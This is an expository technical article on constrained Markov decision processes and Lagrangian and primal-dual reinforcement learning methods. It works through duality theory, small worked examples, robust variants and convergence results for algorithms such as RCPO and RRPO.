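# Primal-dual and Lagrangian methods for constrained and risk-constrained reinforcement learning

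## What is a constrained Markov decision process?

A constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) is a mathematical model of a decision-maker that acts repeatedly to collect reward and must keep one or more running costs within fixed budgets. It extends the Markov decision process, the standard model behind reinforcement learning, in which an agent, such as a robot or a network controller, learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. In a CMDP, more reward is always better, but a cost matters only once it reaches its budget.

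Lagrangian methods handle such problems by training the agent on reward minus weighted cost. The weight, called the Lagrange multiplier, rises while the agent's cost is over budget and falls while it is under budget. Primal-dual methods are Lagrangian methods that update the policy and the multiplier together in small steps. Determining whether this procedure finds the best policy, and whether its final policy stays within the budget, is harder than it looks. Even a problem with one state and two actions shows why.

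### States, policies and budgets

At each step t, the process is in some state sₜ and the agent picks an action aₜ. The probabilities of the next state depend only on the current state and action, not on earlier states or actions. Each state-action pair has a reward r(s, a) and a cost c(s, a). A policy π gives the probability π(a | s) that the agent takes action a in state s. A policy is deterministic if it always takes the same action in a given state, and stochastic otherwise.

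A discount factor γ, at least 0 and below 1, makes later steps count for less. The discounted value of a policy for reward is

R(π) = E[ r(s₀, a₀) + γ r(s₁, a₁) + γ² r(s₂, a₂) + … ],

where the expectation E averages over the starting state, the transitions and the policy's own randomness. The value for cost, C(π), is the same sum with c in place of r. Given a budget d, the constrained problem is to

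maximise R(π) over all policies π, subject to C(π) ≤ d.

A policy is feasible if it meets the constraint. With several costs, each has its own budget. It often helps to express values per step by multiplying the discounted sums by 1 − γ. At γ = 0.99, for example, a budget of 30 on the discounted total becomes 0.3 per step. Many papers, including *Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs* by Lu, Lin and colleagues (2026), instead write the constraint as a second reward that must reach a threshold. Changing the sign of that reward and of the threshold converts one form into the other.

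The budget applies to an expectation, so a feasible policy can far exceed the budget in some episodes if it stays under it in others. This is why risk constraints are studied separately.

Budgets also make the best policy depend on where the agent starts, whereas in the ordinary model a single deterministic policy is best from every start. The blog post *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (2020) gives a two-state example, adapted here by rewriting its second reward as a cost. Only the first step counts (γ = 0) and the budget is 0. In the left state the agent can stay, for no reward and no cost, or move right, for a reward of 1 and a cost of 1. In the right state it can only stay, for a reward of 1 and a cost of −1, which is a credit. An agent that always starts on the left must always stay, because it has no credit to offset the cost of moving. If it starts on the left only 60 per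 cent of the time, the credit from the other starts lets it move right from the left state with probability two-thirds.

Under discounting, the agent does not need to remember the cost it has incurred so far. The same post proves that for any policy, even one that depends on the full history, some policy that depends only on the current state has exactly the same reward and cost values. *Derman's book as inspiration* (Kallenberg, 2012) shows that this equivalence can fail when the objective is a long-run average and the process can settle into separate groups of states.

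### Origins

In *Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, Altman (1999) describes a single controller that minimises one cost subject to inequality constraints on others. The quantities are typically delays, losses and throughputs. Most later work cites this treatment of the model. Kallenberg traces the tools for it to 1960, when D'Epenoux, De Ghellinck and Manne each published a way to write a Markov decision process as a linear program, which maximises a linear function under linear constraints. Manne (1960), in *Linear Programming and Sequential Decisions*, used an example from inventory control and suggested that the technique might be an efficient alternative to the functional equations of dynamic programming.

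The unknowns in the linear program are the frequencies with which the process visits each state and the agent takes each action there. Expected reward and expected cost are both linear in these frequencies, so a budget adds one linear inequality. Cyrus Derman gave a chapter of his 1970 book to problems of this kind, and Kallenberg regards that chapter as the starting point for the constrained theory. Earlier algorithms for the long-run average case worked only if every deterministic policy led to at most one recurring group of states. Derman and Veinott (1972) removed this restriction in *Constrained Markov Decision Chains*.

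Linear programming still fully solves small problems with known transition probabilities. But it requires those probabilities and one variable for every state-action pair. A robot that acts on camera images has too many states to list and no table of transition probabilities, so researchers use Lagrange multipliers for problems like this.

### Why a budget and not a penalty

The alternative is to choose a weight w by hand and train the agent on r − wc. Lu and colleagues motivate their work with a wireless network controller that should maximise throughput while keeping average connectivity above a target rate. Suppose the target is 95 per cent. The designer can express this directly as a constraint by assigning a cost of 1 to every step without a connection and setting a budget of 0.05 per step. To use a penalty instead, the designer must decide how much throughput a lost connection is worth,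 which the network's operators have had no other reason to know. The designer would guess a weight, train the agent, measure the connectivity and guess again, and would have to repeat the process when the traffic changed.

Paternain, Chamon and colleagues (2019) argue in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* that tuning the weights can be as hard as solving the learning problem itself, even for an expert. Each set of weights has its own optimal policy, and no simple relation connects a weight to the cost the resulting policy incurs.

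The same trade-off arises in radio transmission. Zadorojniy and Shwartz (2005) point out that a transmitter designed only to minimise delay should always use its highest power, since that raises the chance that a transmission succeeds. Their formulation therefore minimises delay subject to limits on average and peak power. A designer can enforce the peak limit by removing the actions that exceed it, but average power depends on the whole policy, so limiting it requires an explicit constraint.

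Penalties have the advantage that any existing algorithm runs on them unchanged. Richard Sutton's reward hypothesis also suggests that they should be enough, since it holds that maximising the expected sum of a single reward signal captures everything people mean by goals and purposes. *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* treats constrained problems as evidence against a narrow reading of that claim, because adding the rewards together with fixed weights is in general not enough to solve them. The paper still recommends putting most effort into single-reward methods, because a constrained solver can reuse them with an extra loop that adjusts the weights.

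### The Lagrangian and its dual

The Lagrangian joins reward and constraint in one expression:

L(π, λ) = R(π) − λ (C(π) − d), with λ ≥ 0.

The multiplier λ is the price of a unit of cost. With λ fixed, choosing π to maximise L is an ordinary Markov decision process with reward r − λc, since the leftover term λd is the same for every policy. The dual function records the best value available at each price:

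D(λ) = max over π of L(π, λ).

For any λ ≥ 0, D(λ) is at least as large as the best feasible reward, R⋆. Any feasible policy π has C(π) − d ≤ 0, so the constraint term in the Lagrangian adds a non-negative amount to R(π), and the maximum over all policies is at least as large as this sum. D is also convex, because the Lagrangian for a fixed policy is a straight line in λ with slope d − C(π), and D is the maximum of these lines. Where the best policy at the current λ violates the constraint, this slope is negative, so raising λ lowers D.

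The dual problem is to find the multiplier λ⋆ ≥ 0 that minimizes D, which gives the tightest of these upper bounds. It has one variable per constraint, regardless of the number of states. If the minimum of D equals R⋆, the duality gap is zero and strong duality holds. The constrained problem is not convex in the policy, so strong duality does not follow automatically. Paternain and colleagues prove it for bounded rewards under Slater's condition, using the fact that the problem is linear in the visiting frequencies.

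Slater's condition requires a policy π̃ that meets the budget with room to spare, C(π̃) < d. The room, ξ = d − C(π̃), is the slack. Besides its part in the theorem, the slack puts a ceiling on the price. At λ⋆ the dual function equals R⋆ and is at least L(π̃, λ⋆) = R(π̃) + λ⋆ξ, and therefore

λ⋆ ≤ (R⋆ − R(π̃)) / ξ.

A budget that the agent can only just meet has a small ξ, and the ceiling is then high.

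Complementary slackness ties the price to the spending. If strong duality holds and π⋆ is an optimal policy, then

λ⋆ (C(π⋆) − d) = 0.

Either the multiplier λ⋆ is zero or the optimal policy π⋆ meets the constraint with equality, C(π⋆) = d. This is because L(π⋆, λ⋆) equals R⋆ plus the non-negative term λ⋆(d − C(π⋆)) but cannot exceed D(λ⋆) = R⋆, so that term must be zero.

### An example with two actions

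Suppose there is one state and values are measured per step. The action "fast" has reward 1 and cost 1, while "slow" has reward 0 and cost 0. The budget is 0.3.

A policy is then a single number p, the probability of "fast". Its reward and cost both equal p, so the problem is to maximize p subject to p ≤ 0.3, and the solution is p = 0.3, with reward 0.3. The optimal policy has to be random because the only deterministic policies are "always fast", which exceeds the budget, and "always slow", which has reward 0.

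The Lagrangian is

L(p, λ) = p − λ(p − 0.3) = p(1 − λ) + 0.3λ.

When λ < 1, the factor 1 − λ is positive, so the best reply is p = 1 and D(λ) = 1 − 0.7λ. When λ > 1, the factor is negative, so the best reply is p = 0 and D(λ) = 0.3λ. The two lines meet at λ = 1, where D reaches its minimum of 0.3.

| Multiplier λ | Policy that maximises the Lagrangian | Its cost | D(λ) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | always fast | 1 | 1 |
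| 0.5 | always fast | 1 | 0.65 |
| 1 | any p | anything from 0 to 1 | 0.3 |
| 1.5 | always slow | 0 | 0.45 |
| 2 | always slow | 0 | 0.6 |

The minimum of the dual equals the best feasible reward, so the duality gap is zero. "Always slow" satisfies Slater's condition with slack 0.3 and reward 0, so the optimal multiplier is at most 0.3/0.3 = 1, and λ⋆ equals this bound. The multiplier is positive and the optimal policy uses the whole budget, as complementary slackness requires. λ⋆ is also the shadow price of the budget. For budgets d between 0 and 1 the best reward equals d, so a small increase in the budget raises the best reward by the same amount.

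With a budget of d = 1.2, no policy can overspend, so "always fast" is optimal and λ = 0 minimises the dual. With d = 0, no policy satisfies the constraint strictly, so Slater's condition fails. The duality gap happens to be zero anyway, but every λ ≥ 1 minimises the dual, so the set of optimal multipliers is unbounded.

Constrained problems typically call for randomness of this sort, though usually only a little. *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* credits Altman's book with the result that, with n constraints, some optimal policy randomises in at most n states. A designer may want no randomness at all, since a system that acts randomly is awkward to explain or to hold to account. Ruling it out loses the entire reward in the example, and in general deciding whether a feasible deterministic policy exists is NP-hard, meaning that no known algorithm does it efficiently on all large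 instances. The proof starts from a classic NP-hard problem, deciding whether a route through a network can visit all N points once and return to its start, and turns it into a constrained problem. States are the points, actions are the links out of each point, and every departure from a chosen home point has a cost of 1. Two constraints force the discounted cost from home to equal 1/(1 − γᴺ) exactly, which a deterministic policy can achieve only by following such a route.

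The table also shows that a fixed penalty is not equivalent to a budget here, because no multiplier makes p = 0.3 the agent's clear choice. With a multiplier below 1 the agent always goes fast, above 1 it always goes slow, and at exactly 1 every policy scores 0.3. The blog post uses the term "scalarization fallacy" for the belief that choosing the right multiplier is enough, and it compares the situation to rock-paper-scissors. Every strategy breaks even against an opponent who plays at random, but only random play leaves that opponent nothing to exploit. Similarly, p = 0.3 is the only policy for which no multiplier lowers the Lagrangian below 0.3. At p = 0.5 raising the multiplier lowers the Lagrangian without limit, and at p = 0.1 a multiplier of zero lowers it to 0.1, but at p = 0.3 it stays at 0.3 for every multiplier.

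This helps explain two results that seem to conflict. Paternain and colleagues (2019) described the constrained and penalised problems as equivalent. *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021), by the same four researchers, reported a simple example in which no linear combination of the rewards induces the desired optimal policy. The 2019 theorem is about the optimal value, which can be correct, as it is at λ = 1 here, while the policy remains undetermined.

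## Why can multipliers solve the problem exactly?

In the two-action example, reward and cost are both linear in p, so a zero duality gap is unsurprising. But when an agent makes two decisions in a row, its reward can depend on the product of two probabilities, and optimisation problems with such products often have a gap. The proof that constrained Markov decision processes have no gap describes a policy by how much time the agent spends on each state-action pair, rather than by its action probabilities.

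### Why a gap would be expected

Expected reward need not be concave in the policy, so the textbook theorem that derives zero duality gap from concavity and Slater's condition does not apply directly. Suppose an agent opens a first door with probability p and, if it gets through, opens a second with probability q. It earns a reward of 1 for passing both doors and 0 otherwise, so its expected reward without discounting is pq. An agent that always opens both doors earns 1, and one that opens neither earns 0. If expected reward were concave, the policy halfway between them, p = q = 1/2, would earn at least their average of 1/2, but it earns only 1/4.

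A picture helps to show what a gap is. Plot each policy as a point, with its cost on the horizontal axis and its reward on the vertical axis. The definition of the dual function implies that every policy satisfies

R(π) ≤ D(λ) + λ (C(π) − d).

The right-hand side is a line of slope λ that lies on or above all the points and has height D(λ) at the budget. Minimising D finds the line that is lowest at the budget. If the upper edge of the set of points is concave, this line touches the edge at the budget. If the edge dips at the budget, the line touches points to the left and right instead, and the gap is the line's height above the edge at the budget.

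The two-action example has such a sag if the agent can use only deterministic policies. Only two points remain, "always slow" at (0, 0) and "always fast" at (1, 1). The line through them has height 0.3 at the budget of 0.3, but "always slow", the only feasible policy, earns 0, so the gap is 0.3.

### Occupancy measures and the linear program

The occupancy measure of a policy is the discounted share of time it spends on each state-action pair:

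ρ(s, a) = (1 − γ) Σₜ γᵗ Pr(sₜ = s, aₜ = a).

The factor 1 − γ makes the shares add up to 1. Grouping the expected discounted reward by state-action pair instead of by time step gives

(1 − γ) R(π) = Σ r(s, a) ρ(s, a),

and the same holds for C(π) with c in place of r. Reward and cost are therefore both linear in ρ, however complicated they are as functions of the action probabilities.

Not every set of shares is achievable, because the agent can only spend time in states that it reaches. Let μ(s) be the probability of starting in s and P(s | s′, a′) the transition probability. Then for every state s,

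Σₐ ρ(s, a) = (1 − γ) μ(s) + γ Σ P(s | s′, a′) ρ(s′, a′),

where the last sum runs over all pairs (s′, a′). The time spent in a state equals the arrivals from the start and from earlier steps. Conversely, any non-negative ρ that satisfies these flow equations is the occupancy measure of some policy, namely the one that takes action a in state s with probability ρ(s, a) / Σ ρ(s, a′), the sum being over the actions a′. In a state that the agent never reaches, any action will do.

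The conditions are linear, so a weighted average of two achievable occupancy measures also satisfies them, which makes the achievable set convex. For continuous states and actions, Paternain and colleagues take the set's convexity and compactness from a 1988 paper by Vivek Borkar.

Averaging occupancy measures is different from averaging action probabilities. In the door example, averaging the occupancy measures of "open both" and "open neither" with equal weight gives an agent that passes the first door half the time and always opens the second door when it gets there, because only "open both" reaches it. The matching policy has p = 1/2 and q = 1, and it earns 1/2, exactly the average of the two original policies' returns.

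The constrained problem is now a linear program in the unknowns ρ(s, a):

maximise Σ r(s, a) ρ(s, a) / (1 − γ)

subject to Σ c(s, a) ρ(s, a) / (1 − γ) ≤ d, the flow equations, and ρ(s, a) ≥ 0.

This form also explains why an optimal policy needs little randomness. A linear program of this kind has an optimal solution at a corner of its feasible set. At that corner, the number of non-zero unknowns is at most the number of flow equations for visited states plus the number n of budgets. Each visited state needs at least one action, so the policy has at most n extra actions across all visited states.

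For finitely many states and actions, the duality theorem of linear programming gives a zero gap whenever some policy is feasible. This is why the two-action example has no gap at d = 0, even though Slater's condition fails there. Paternain and colleagues wanted a result that also covers continuous problems, for which they need Slater's condition.

### The proof of zero duality gap

Their proof studies how the best reward changes with the budget. The perturbation function v(b) is the largest reward of any policy whose cost is at most b, or −∞ if no policy meets that budget, so R⋆ = v(d). In the two-action example, v(b) = b for budgets between 0 and 1, and v(b) = 1 for larger budgets.

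The main step is to show that v is concave. Take two budgets b₁ and b₂ that some policy can meet, with optimal policies π₁ and π₂, and a weight m between 0 and 1. Mix the occupancy measures of the two policies with weights m and 1 − m. By convexity some policy has this mixture as its occupancy measure. By linearity it earns m v(b₁) + (1 − m) v(b₂) and costs at most m b₁ + (1 − m) b₂. The best policy for the mixed budget does at least as well, so

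v(m b₁ + (1 − m) b₂) ≥ m v(b₁) + (1 − m) v(b₂).

If no policy can meet one of the budgets, the right-hand side is −∞ and the inequality holds trivially.

Paternain and colleagues then cite a known result, which they call Fenchel–Moreau: concavity of v and Slater's condition together imply strong duality. With one constraint the argument is short. Slater's condition means that slightly smaller budgets than d are still feasible, so d lies inside the range where v is finite. A concave function has a line of finite slope through any such interior point that lies on or above its graph. Call the slope λ⋆. It cannot be negative, since a larger budget never lowers the best reward. For any policy π,

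R(π) ≤ v(C(π)) ≤ R⋆ + λ⋆ (C(π) − d).

Moving the last term to the left gives L(π, λ⋆) ≤ R⋆ for every policy, and hence D(λ⋆) ≤ R⋆. The dual function is never below R⋆, so D(λ⋆) = R⋆ and the gap is zero. The same argument works for several budgets if a plane replaces the line.

Without Slater's condition, the slope can be infinite. For example, suppose an agent picks a number a between 0 and 1, with reward √a, cost a and a budget of 0. It must pick a = 0, which gives a reward of 0. For λ ≥ 1/2, the dual function is 1/(4λ), which approaches 0 as λ grows but never reaches it, so no finite multiplier is optimal.

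### How large the multiplier can be

In the proof, the optimal multiplier λ⋆ is the slope of v at the budget. The earlier upper bound on λ⋆, the reward difference R⋆ − R(π̃) divided by the slack ξ, is the slope of the line from the point for policy π̃ to the optimum. Because v is concave, its slope at the budget cannot exceed the slope of this line. In the two-action example, both slopes are 1.

*Deterministic Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods for Continuous-Space Constrained MDPs* (Rozada, Ding and colleagues, 2024) gives a version of this bound that also covers multipliers that are only nearly optimal. If D(λ) ≤ a, then a ≥ D(λ) ≥ R(π̃) + λξ, so λ ≤ (a − R(π̃)) / ξ. In the example, any multiplier with D(λ) ≤ 0.36 is at most 0.36/0.3 = 1.2, and D(1.2) = 0.36.

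R⋆ is unknown in advance, but if rewards lie between 0 and 1, no discounted total exceeds 1/(1 − γ), so the optimal multiplier is at most 1/((1 − γ)ξ). For example, if γ = 0.99 and the slack ξ on the discounted total is 10, the optimal multiplier is at most 10. Rozada and colleagues use this bound to confine the multiplier to a fixed interval, which keeps the Lagrangian bounded.

### When a network represents the policy

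The theorem assumes the agent can use any policy, but a neural network with parameters θ can represent only some policies. Paternain and colleagues call a family of policies π_θ ε-universal if, for every policy π, there is a θ for which π_θ is within ε of π in every state. The distance in state s is the sum over actions of |π(a | s) − π_θ(a | s)|, or the integral if actions are continuous.

These errors build up over an episode, but discounting keeps their total finite. Each step adds at most ε to the mismatch from the previous step, so at step t the two state-action distributions differ by at most (t + 1)ε. Weighting step t by (1 − γ)γᵗ and summing over all steps bounds the distance between the two occupancy measures by ε/(1 − γ).

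The bound on values follows because reward and cost are linear in the occupancy measure. With values per step, the minimum D_θ⋆ of the dual over the network's policies satisfies

R⋆ ≥ D_θ⋆ ≥ R⋆ − (B₀ + λ_ε B) ε/(1 − γ).

Here B₀ and B bound the size of the reward and the cost, and λ_ε is the optimal multiplier after tightening the budget by Bε/(1 − γ). If no policy can meet the tighter budget, λ_ε is infinite and the bound gives no information. Paternain and colleagues state the result for discounted totals, but they drop a factor of 1/(1 − γ) in the proof, and the loss for totals scales with ε/(1 − γ)².

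The paper summarises the result as "almost no price to pay", which is true only when ε is very small compared with 1 − γ. If γ = 0.99 and rewards and costs have size at most 1, then with ε = 0.01 the bound allows a loss of 1 + λ_ε per step, which is no guarantee. With ε = 0.0001, it allows a loss of 0.01(1 + λ_ε) per step.

Such a small ε is also hard to achieve with commonly used networks. These typically output the mean, and sometimes the variance, of a distribution over actions, and Paternain and colleagues concede that such networks are not universal in general. A network that outputs the mean and variance of a Gaussian, however many layers it has, cannot represent a policy that makes a robot swerve left or right with equal probability and never go straight. In the two-action example, a network that always picks one action differs from p = 0.5 by |0.5| + |0.5| = 1, so it is not ε-universal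 for any ε below 1.

In their experiment, an agent crosses a grid to a goal by one of two bridges and must avoid the unsafe bridge, which lies on the shorter route, with 99 per cent probability. When a shortest-path algorithm finds the exact best policy at each multiplier, the duality gap effectively vanishes. Merging neighbouring cells, which forces the agent to behave the same way in all of them, widens the gap, and with the coarsest merging the agent fails to learn a successful policy. The grid is small enough to compute everything exactly, so the experiment illustrates the theorems but is weak evidence about large networks. *Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Optimized Certainty Equivalents* (2025) extends the parametrised bound to a constraint on risk, for each fixed value of an auxiliary variable.

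### Deterministic policies

The proof fails if the agent must use a deterministic policy, because mixing the occupancy measures of two deterministic policies usually gives the occupancy measure of a randomised one. This causes the gap of 0.3 in the two-action example. Rozada and colleagues show that many continuous problems have no gap even with deterministic policies, provided that the problems are non-atomic, meaning that neither the starting distribution nor any transition puts positive probability on a single state.

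A deterministic policy can use noise in the state in place of a coin flip. Suppose the state in the two-action example also includes a sensor reading u, drawn uniformly between 0 and 1 at each step and irrelevant to reward and cost. The rule "go fast if u is below 0.3" is deterministic because it fixes the action for each state, and it has cost 0.3 and reward 0.3. Varying the threshold from 0 to 1 gives every point on the line between the two original points, which closes the gap.

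In general, Rozada and colleagues rely on theorems by Eugene Feinberg and Alexey Piunovskiy. In a non-atomic discounted problem, deterministic policies achieve the same set of reward-cost pairs as all policies, and this set is convex. The set of deterministic occupancy measures is still not convex, but v is concave because it depends only on the reward-cost pairs. With Slater's condition, the duality gap is therefore zero.

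The assumption is mild for physical systems, where the next position usually includes some continuous disturbance such as Gaussian noise. Even when a suitable deterministic policy exists, though, it may be hard to find. To imitate a coin flip, it may have to switch between actions over tiny differences in the state, which a smooth network may represent badly. To prove that their algorithm converges, Rozada and colleagues also assume that the long-run value is concave in the action once they add a quadratic penalty.

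Non-atomicity does not guarantee a zero duality gap for every kind of constraint. *Strong Duality in Risk-Constrained Nonconvex Functional Programming* (2022) gives a non-atomic problem with a positive gap, in which the constraint limits the average of the worst outcomes.

### Uncertain transition probabilities

So far the transition probabilities have been fixed, even if the agent does not know them. A robust constrained problem allows a range of transition models and judges each policy by its lowest reward and highest cost over that range. Earlier primal-dual work on such problems assumed strong duality. *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (Ma, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives a two-state counterexample to this assumption.

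The agent starts in a state where every step has a reward of 1 and a cost of 1. It can stay, or it can try to leave, which succeeds with an unknown probability q between 0.25 and 0.75. The second state has no reward and no cost and always leads back to the first. The discount factor is 0.5. If the agent tries to leave with probability x, its discounted reward and cost are both 4/(2 + xq). (Ma and colleagues write the constraint as a minimum on time in the second state, which is equivalent.)

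The example's published numbers need a correction. The threshold corresponds to a budget of 1, and the reported gap is 21/22, but no policy is feasible because even an agent that always tries to leave has a worst-case cost of 16/9. A budget of 17/9 makes the example work.

If q were known, every policy's reward would equal its cost, so the points would lie on a straight line and there would be no gap. When q is unknown, the lowest reward occurs at q = 0.75, where the agent leaves easily, and the highest cost occurs at q = 0.25, where it tends to get stuck.

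| Probability of trying to leave | Worst-case cost | Worst-case reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 2 |
| 8/17 ≈ 0.47 | 17/9 ≈ 1.89 | 1.70 |
| 1 | 16/9 ≈ 1.78 | 16/11 ≈ 1.45 |

The middle row is the best feasible policy, because trying to leave less often would exceed the budget and trying more often would lose reward. Eliminating x gives worst-case reward as a function of worst-case cost, R = C/(3 − C), whose curve lies below the straight line between its endpoints. The budget is halfway between the two extreme costs, so the line's value at the budget is the average of the two extreme rewards, 19/11 ≈ 1.727. This value is the minimum of the dual function, reached at λ = 27/11, so the duality gap is 19/11 − 17/10 = 3/110, about 0.027.

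The mixing step of the proof fails. The agent must try to leave with probability 8/19 to earn the average of the two extreme rewards, but with probability 8/17 to incur the average of the two extreme costs. Each number comes from a correct mixture of occupancy measures, but under a different transition model, and one policy cannot have both probabilities. The failure also makes the multiplier less useful than in the two-action example, where all policies tie at λ = 1. Here the best feasible policy has a Lagrangian of 1.70 at every multiplier, and an agent that maximises the Lagrangian exactly will never choose it because the better of the two extremes always reaches at least 1.727.

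The gap closes if the agent flips a fair coin at the start of each episode to choose between "always stay" and "always try to leave" and follows that policy throughout. Its worst-case reward is then 19/11 and its worst-case cost is 17/9. In an ordinary discounted problem, this randomization gains nothing because some single policy has the same occupancy measure. Ma and colleagues note that Zhang and others proved strong duality for robust problems in 2024 by allowing such randomization, but set the result aside because it uses a different set of policies from the classical one.

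Their own method, Rectified Robust Policy Optimization (RRPO), does without multipliers. It adapts an earlier algorithm, CRPO, which improves the reward while all constraints hold and otherwise reduces a cost that is over budget. RRPO adds a target for the reward and treats it as one more constraint. At each iteration it estimates the policy's worst-case values and does one of three things:

- If any cost is over budget by more than a tolerance δ, it changes the policy to reduce that cost.
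- If the costs are acceptable but the reward is more than δ below the target, it changes the policy to raise the reward.
- If everything is within tolerance, it stores the policy and sets the target to that policy's reward. The published pseudocode lists no policy update for this case.

RRPO returns the best policy it has stored. Ma and colleagues prove that after T iterations this policy's reward is within O(1/√T) + O(c) of the optimum and its constraint violation has the same order, where c measures how far apart the possible transition models can be. More training does not remove the part that depends on c, and in the counterexample c is 0.5, much larger than the gap of 0.027. The theorem also assumes that every policy visits every state, but in the counterexample an agent that always stays never visits the second state. The guarantee therefore does not show that RRPO would do better than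 a dual method on the problem that motivated it, and Ma and colleagues say that a primal-dual algorithm may still converge to the best policy when the gap is positive.

The experiments offer some support. On a grid that becomes slippery after training, RRPO learns the longer, safe route while CRPO learns the short one. In a task where a car must climb a hill without speeding, RRPO incurs much less cost when gravity is stronger than expected. Both comparisons are with a non-robust method, so they show the benefit of planning for the worst case, not of avoiding multipliers. Only a test on a simulated running robot with an energy limit includes a robust primal-dual method. RRPO earns more reward within the limit in that test.

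## How does a primal-dual algorithm train a policy?

An agent that learns from experience cannot compute the dual function, because it does not know the transition probabilities and cannot try every policy. It can only run its current policy, record the rewards and costs, and use them to adjust the policy and the multiplier.

### One iteration

A typical implementation has three neural networks. The actor is the policy itself. A reward critic and a cost critic predict how much reward and cost the agent will still collect from a given state. Iteration k has four steps:

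1. The agent runs the policy πₖ for a batch of episodes. The average cost per episode, Ĉ, is an estimate of C(πₖ).
2. The critics turn the record into advantages. The reward advantage A_R(s, a) is the extra reward the agent expects from taking action a in state s, compared with what the policy earns from s on average. The cost advantage A_C(s, a) is the same quantity for cost.
3. The algorithm changes the actor so that actions with a high value of A_R − λₖA_C become more likely.
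4. The algorithm updates the multiplier with a step size η: λₖ₊₁ = max(0, λₖ + η(Ĉ − d)).

Step 4 updates λ by gradient descent on the Lagrangian, whose slope in λ is d − C(π). Taking the maximum with 0 projects λ back to the allowed range, λ ≥ 0. Otherwise, a long stretch with cost below d would make λ negative, which would reward the agent for incurring cost.

The order of steps 3 and 4 varies. *CSPO* (Belouadah, Kubler and Le Traon, 2026) updates the policy using the old multiplier, then updates the multiplier using the cost measured before the policy changed. The function calls listed in *Lagrangian Methods*, a guide to the open-source safe reinforcement learning library OmniSafe, update the multiplier first, so the policy reacts to a cost overrun one batch sooner.

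In the two-action example, p is the probability of "fast" and the budget is 0.3. Suppose p and λ are both 0.5 and both step sizes are 0.1. The Lagrangian's slope in p is 1 − λ = 0.5, so p rises to 0.55. The excess cost is 0.5 − 0.3 = 0.2, so λ rises to 0.52.

### Why the multiplier must move slowly

Dual descent trains the policy almost to convergence before each change of λ. At λ = 0.5, the Lagrangian is maximized at p = 1, which has an excess cost of 0.7, so the same step size takes λ to 0.57. This excess is the rate at which the dual function D falls as λ rises. By the envelope theorem, a small change to the policy has no first-order effect on the Lagrangian at a maximum, so only the direct effect of λ remains. Each multiplier update is therefore a downhill step on D, which is convex.

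A primal-dual method updates the multiplier λ using the amount by which a partly trained policy's cost exceeds the budget. This excess can have the wrong sign. For example, at p = 0.2 and λ = 0.5, the cost is under budget, so the method lowers λ even though its optimal value is 1.

But dual descent requires a lot of training. In *Towards a Practical Understanding of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues, 2025), training one policy takes 35 million steps. Training a new policy for each of twenty multiplier updates would take 700 million.

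Two-timescale stochastic approximation is the theory behind a compromise that needs less computation. The policy and the multiplier λ both change continually, but λ changes ever more slowly relative to the policy. λ hardly changes while the policy adapts, so the policy moves towards a best response to the current λ. By the time λ has changed appreciably, the policy has nearly adapted to it, so the measured excess is close to the one that dual descent would use.

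The theory sets three conditions on the policy step size η_θ(k) and the multiplier step size η_λ(k):

- Σ η_θ(k) = Σ η_λ(k) = ∞. The steps add up to an unlimited distance, so the algorithm can reach a solution from any starting point.
- Σ (η_θ(k)² + η_λ(k)²) < ∞. The steps shrink fast enough for the sampling noise to average out.
- η_λ(k)/η_θ(k) → 0. The multiplier becomes arbitrarily slow compared with the policy.

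For example, η_θ(k) = k^(−0.6) and η_λ(k) = 1/k satisfy all three. After 100,000 iterations, the multiplier's step size is one-hundredth of the policy's.

### What the convergence theorems promise

*An actor-critic algorithm for constrained Markov decision processes* (Borkar, 2005) applied this analysis to constrained problems and used the envelope theorem to justify the multiplier update. Its algorithm dealt with long-run average cost and was impractical for large problems because it stored its values in a lookup table.

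Bhatnagar (2010), in *An actor–critic algorithm with function approximation for discounted cost constrained Markov decision processes*, replaced the table with parametrised approximations and allowed several inequality constraints. The algorithm estimates which way to move by nudging all the policy's parameters at once in a random direction and observing the effect, so the number of trials does not grow with the number of parameters. Bhatnagar and Lakshmanan (2012), in *An Online Actor–Critic Algorithm with Function Approximation for Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, applied the same approach to long-run averages.

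Bhatnagar proved in 2010 that the algorithm converges almost surely to a locally optimal policy. "Almost surely" means with probability one over the randomness in the samples. The theorem describes only the limit of an infinite run, so it doesn't bound how long convergence takes or how much the policy violates the constraints along the way. "Locally" means that small changes to the parameters do not improve the policy, though a very different policy might earn far more reward.

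Algorithms usually cap the multiplier λ at λ_max. If λ settles below this cap, the policy that training converges to is within budget, because λ would otherwise still be rising. If λ settles at λ_max, the policy may still be over budget.

Tessler, Mankowitz and Mannor (2018), in *Reward Constrained Policy Optimization*, rule out the last case by assuming that every local minimum of the cost is feasible. If λ has no cap, it keeps rising while the cost exceeds the budget, until the agent does little except reduce cost. Under the assumption, the agent then cannot get stuck above the budget. Without the assumption, they write, the constraint is only a regularising term, and λ_max sets its maximum strength.

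The standard two-timescale theorem, which Tessler and colleagues take from a 2008 textbook by Borkar, also requires the policy to converge to a unique limit when λ is held fixed, and that limit to change gradually as λ changes. In the two-action example, the limit jumps from p = 1 to p = 0 as λ passes 1 and is not unique at λ = 1. The theorem therefore does not cover even this small problem unless something smooths the policy's response.

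### Reward Constrained Policy Optimization

Tessler and colleagues wanted to handle constraints that a critic cannot easily learn, such as a limit on a robot's average torque over an episode. A critic learns from a recursion in which a state's value equals the immediate reward plus the discounted value of the next state. An average over an episode does not follow this recursion.

The RCPO algorithm uses two measures of cost. It trains the actor and critic on the discounted sum of r − λc, but updates the multiplier λ using the original constraint, measured on whole episodes. RCPO has only one critic, whose predictions go out of date whenever λ changes, so it needs three timescales, with the critic updating fastest, the actor more slowly and the multiplier slowest. The convergence theorem assumes that every local minimum of the discounted cost satisfies the original constraint. This is plausible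 for a torque limit, because a robot that applies no torque minimises both measures.

In a grid world where a rover must limit its probability of hitting a rock, RCPO converged faster and with less variance than a Lagrangian method that estimated everything from whole episodes. Tessler and colleagues also trained six simulated robots with torque limited to 25 per cent, and compared RCPO with penalties that stayed fixed throughout training. One of these was λ = 0.1:

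| Robot | RCPO: torque | RCPO: reward | Fixed λ = 0.1: torque | Fixed λ = 0.1: reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swimmer | 24% | 72.7 | 32.8% | 16.5 |
| Walker2d | 25.2% | 591.6 | 13.6% | 823.5 |
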